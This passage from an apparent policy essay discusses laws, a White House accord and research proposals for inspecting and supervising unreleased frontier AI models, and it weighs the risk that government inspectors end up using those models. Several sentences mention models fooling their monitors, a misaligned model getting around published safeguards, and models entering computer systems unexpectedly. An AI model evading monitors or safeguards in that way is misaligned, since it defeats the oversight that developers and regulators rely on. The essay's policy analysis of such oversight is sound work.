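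Lawyers disagree about when some of these duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the safety framework isn't due until 2028, while MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* says most of the law takes effect in 2027. Both say audits start in 2028, and MultiState notes that this leaves about a year and a half to train auditors. Anthropic's capabilities recently advanced by about two years' worth of progress in one year, so the first auditors may face models much stronger than the ones lawmakers had in mind.

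| Law | What creates a duty for an unreleased model | Who receives information | What they can do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Putting a system that contains the model into service in the EU, though a company may dispute this | The Commission's AI Office | Demand more documents, test the model, impose fines |
| California SB 53 | Internal use by a large developer | The Office of Emergency Services, in confidence | Review the summaries; the attorney general can seek penalties |
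| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Internal use by a large developer, within New York | State officials, in confidence | Review the summaries; the attorney general can seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315, from 2027 | Internal use by a large developer | The emergency management agency; also the attorney general and the public for audits, from 2028 | Compare the company's account with an auditor's; the attorney general can seek penalties |

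An auditor in Illinois can find that a company has fully followed its own framework even if the framework is too weak. The fines are also small. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or about 18 hours of revenue for the smallest company covered.

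The state laws keep inspecting a model separate from using it. An emergency management office receives only documents, and it has little reason to want a model that can break into foreign networks. But California's statute lets state officials pass incident reports to the federal government.

Federal law would not necessarily cover in-house models better. Kwon and Casper point out that under the proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, penalties apply only when a company releases a system. Regulators would also have to know which companies to investigate, and they may not learn that a purely internal model exists without an inspection.

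### The White House accord

The federal government has so far asked companies to inspect themselves. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI (which the White House now lists as SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the four layers of control that the accord calls for. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment. A team inside the company checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it independently, and a board committee receives their reports and makes sure that problems get fixed. The monitoring covers training as well as deployment, so the accord applies even to models that a company never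 releases.

On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are also to announce by that date how they will set up controls that, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

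The accord's steps and deadlines are voluntary and create no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called the accord morally binding. The accord acknowledges that turning the steps into law may eventually make sense. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a move in the opposite direction from the June order on reviewing models before release.

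Missing a deadline would embarrass a company, which may matter if it is preparing to sell shares to the public. But a company could meet every deadline with a weak audit. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies will write the minimum standards themselves, and they are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for setting those standards.

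Missing groundwork is also a problem for stricter proposals. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that the duties listed in OpenAI's June blueprint for federal rules are really a sequence of steps with unstated prerequisites. The blueprint's most important parts, including the audits, the tests for severe risks and a condition on government purchases, depend on those prerequisites.

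The accord gives officials no part in the audits, so it largely avoids the danger that government inspectors will become users of the models. But the auditor reports to the board of the company that hired it, so officials and the public might never learn about a serious fault in an unreleased model.

### What a company should disclose

Laws that require a company to report on its internal models specify little about what the report should contain. Charnock and colleagues listed questions whose answers would make such reports useful.

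Some of the questions are about what the models can do, such as how they score on tests of AI research and how much of the company's internal computing goes to running them. Others are about how people use the models, such as how long a model works without anyone steering it and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company should also say whether it has tried to get its models to fool the systems that monitor them, which uses of the models it forbids, and roughly how many employees have access.

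For a self-improving AI, the question about expert review may be the most revealing. If a company answered 5%, outsiders would learn that 95% of the changes to how it builds its next model took effect without expert review.

Charnock and colleagues propose that a company give the public a summary and keep the details for regulators and for auditors bound by confidentiality agreements. The company would immediately tell auditors how an internal model was related to its other models, and would tell the public after a short delay. It would report test scores after each major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner.

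Charnock and colleagues take two objections seriously. If a company announced that it had moved much of its computing power to internal research, its rivals might rush to do the same. A detailed account of its safeguards could help a thief or a misaligned model get around them. They think redacted summaries would address most of these concerns, but admit that a company may still dislike what regulators conclude from the details.

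None of the answers would let an agency run the model, but they would all come from the company. An inspector checking whether monitors catch bad behaviour would have to test them by giving the model tasks and watching what it does. Thorough inspection therefore requires some use of the model, and the rules have to limit what inspectors can do with it.

### A supervisor who can say no

Even a well-informed inspector may have no power to act. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an evaluator, who can look at a system and warn people about it, from a supervisor, who can also stop the company from going ahead.

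One proposal would put a team inside each leading laboratory with the same access as employees. The companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent body, so that no company paid its own inspectors or could dismiss them. The team would take a concern first to a named senior person, then to the company's board and finally to the independent body, with a time limit at each step. The team could halt only the start of a very large training run, the release of a model above a set level of capability, or the use of AI agents outside a sandbox.

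The companies would also publish how long each generation took to build and how long an independent team took to check it. Suppose a company builds a new model every 30 days, and an independent team needs 45 days to check each one. After a year, the company has built 12 models and the team has checked eight. Comparing the two times would show outsiders when a company was building models faster than reviewers could check them, but Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't measure safety, since a long review can still be a bad one.

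The power to stop a model is different from the power to use it. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention the tribunes of ancient Rome, who could forbid an action but couldn't give orders. A supervisor who could only stop a model might delay a company's research for bad reasons, but couldn't tell its AI to attack anyone.

Under their proposal, companies would first publish who holds each of these powers, which any company could do alone. The power to stop would come later, first by contract and eventually by law, because a company could walk away from a contract if stopping were expensive. They disclose that three of them work on tools for reviewing decisions like these, so they could benefit if companies adopted the idea. There is also a risk that such powers go unused. The Swiss bank supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about it for years, but never used the strongest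 of them before the bank collapsed in 2023.

They also apply their rules to armies and spy agencies. They expect these organisations to publish less about their AI systems than anyone else, and think those systems are the most likely to cause irreversible damage. Every defence programme that uses advanced AI would have to record who decided to use it, who objected and what happened. Officials could classify a record's contents but not its existence.

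### Keeping inspectors from becoming users

There is some evidence that inspecting a model can lead a government to use it. The NSA's British counterparts reportedly got Mythos Preview through the institute that had inspected it. In the United States, the NSA both uses Mythos and helps decide which models the government reviews. The task force that coordinates federal AI policy reports to the country's intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). The government is also a large customer. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) says that eight AI companies agreed in May to put their systems on the military's classified networks.

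A company that refused inspection would deprive the public of an outside check and do little to stop a determined government, because a government can want a model without having inspected it. Officials can read about Anthropic's unreleased models in Axios, and the Pentagon had been using Claude for well over a year before it threatened the company.

Inspection can give a government the practical means to use the model: accounts, copies of the weights, and staff who know how to run it. A company can limit all of these by having inspectors work on its own machines, as OpenAI's private assessors do, and closing their accounts when the tests end. The rules also have to cover what the model produces during a test. An inspector who asks a model to break into widely used software may end up with a working attack, which a spy agency could use without access to the model. Inspectors should therefore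 leave with only scores and written findings, and report any software flaws to the people who can fix them.

Separate bodies would make these rules easier to enforce. NASA has its most critical software checked by a team with its own experts, managers and budget, because independence in only one of these isn't enough. An inspection agency could be separate from the army and the spy agencies in the same way. But if they all answer to the same president, he can order the inspectors to share what they know. The Commerce Department is separate from the army and the spy agencies, but it still used its own assessment of Fable 5 to cut off foreigners' access.

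Inspection is safest when the inspectors couldn't use what they inspect. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors onto their missile sites, without concern that the inspectors would launch the missiles. Among present arrangements, California's emergency office comes closest to this, but it receives only summaries. The NSA, by contrast, has some of the best access to Anthropic's models and the strongest reasons to use them.

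Independent auditors could fill part of the gap because they can have deep access to the models without working for a military. But a company that hires and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. Arthur Andersen earned millions from Enron and approved its accounts until both firms collapsed. Illinois bans auditors from having financial interests, but the developer still hires them. It would be better for a common fund to hire and pay auditors, as long as neither the companies nor the agencies that want the models choose who runs it.

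Public records would make it harder for an agency to use a model unnoticed, though they wouldn't prevent it. A record could list each agency with access, the dates, and whether the access was to inspect or to use, without revealing what the model can do. If an agency appeared as an inspector in March and as a user in June, legislators could ask why. Nobody can ask now, because the federal review framework is secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged Trump to publish it, objecting to a confidential process that gives the government priority access.

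Officials may reply that even a bare list would tell an adversary which models interest the military. They could reduce that risk by giving unreleased models code numbers and publishing entries after a delay. Making agencies keep the list honestly is harder. Rosenbacke and colleagues would rely on legislatures, which can refuse to fund a programme that has no record. But legislators can only do that if they know about the programme, and most of Congress didn't know about the Manhattan Project.
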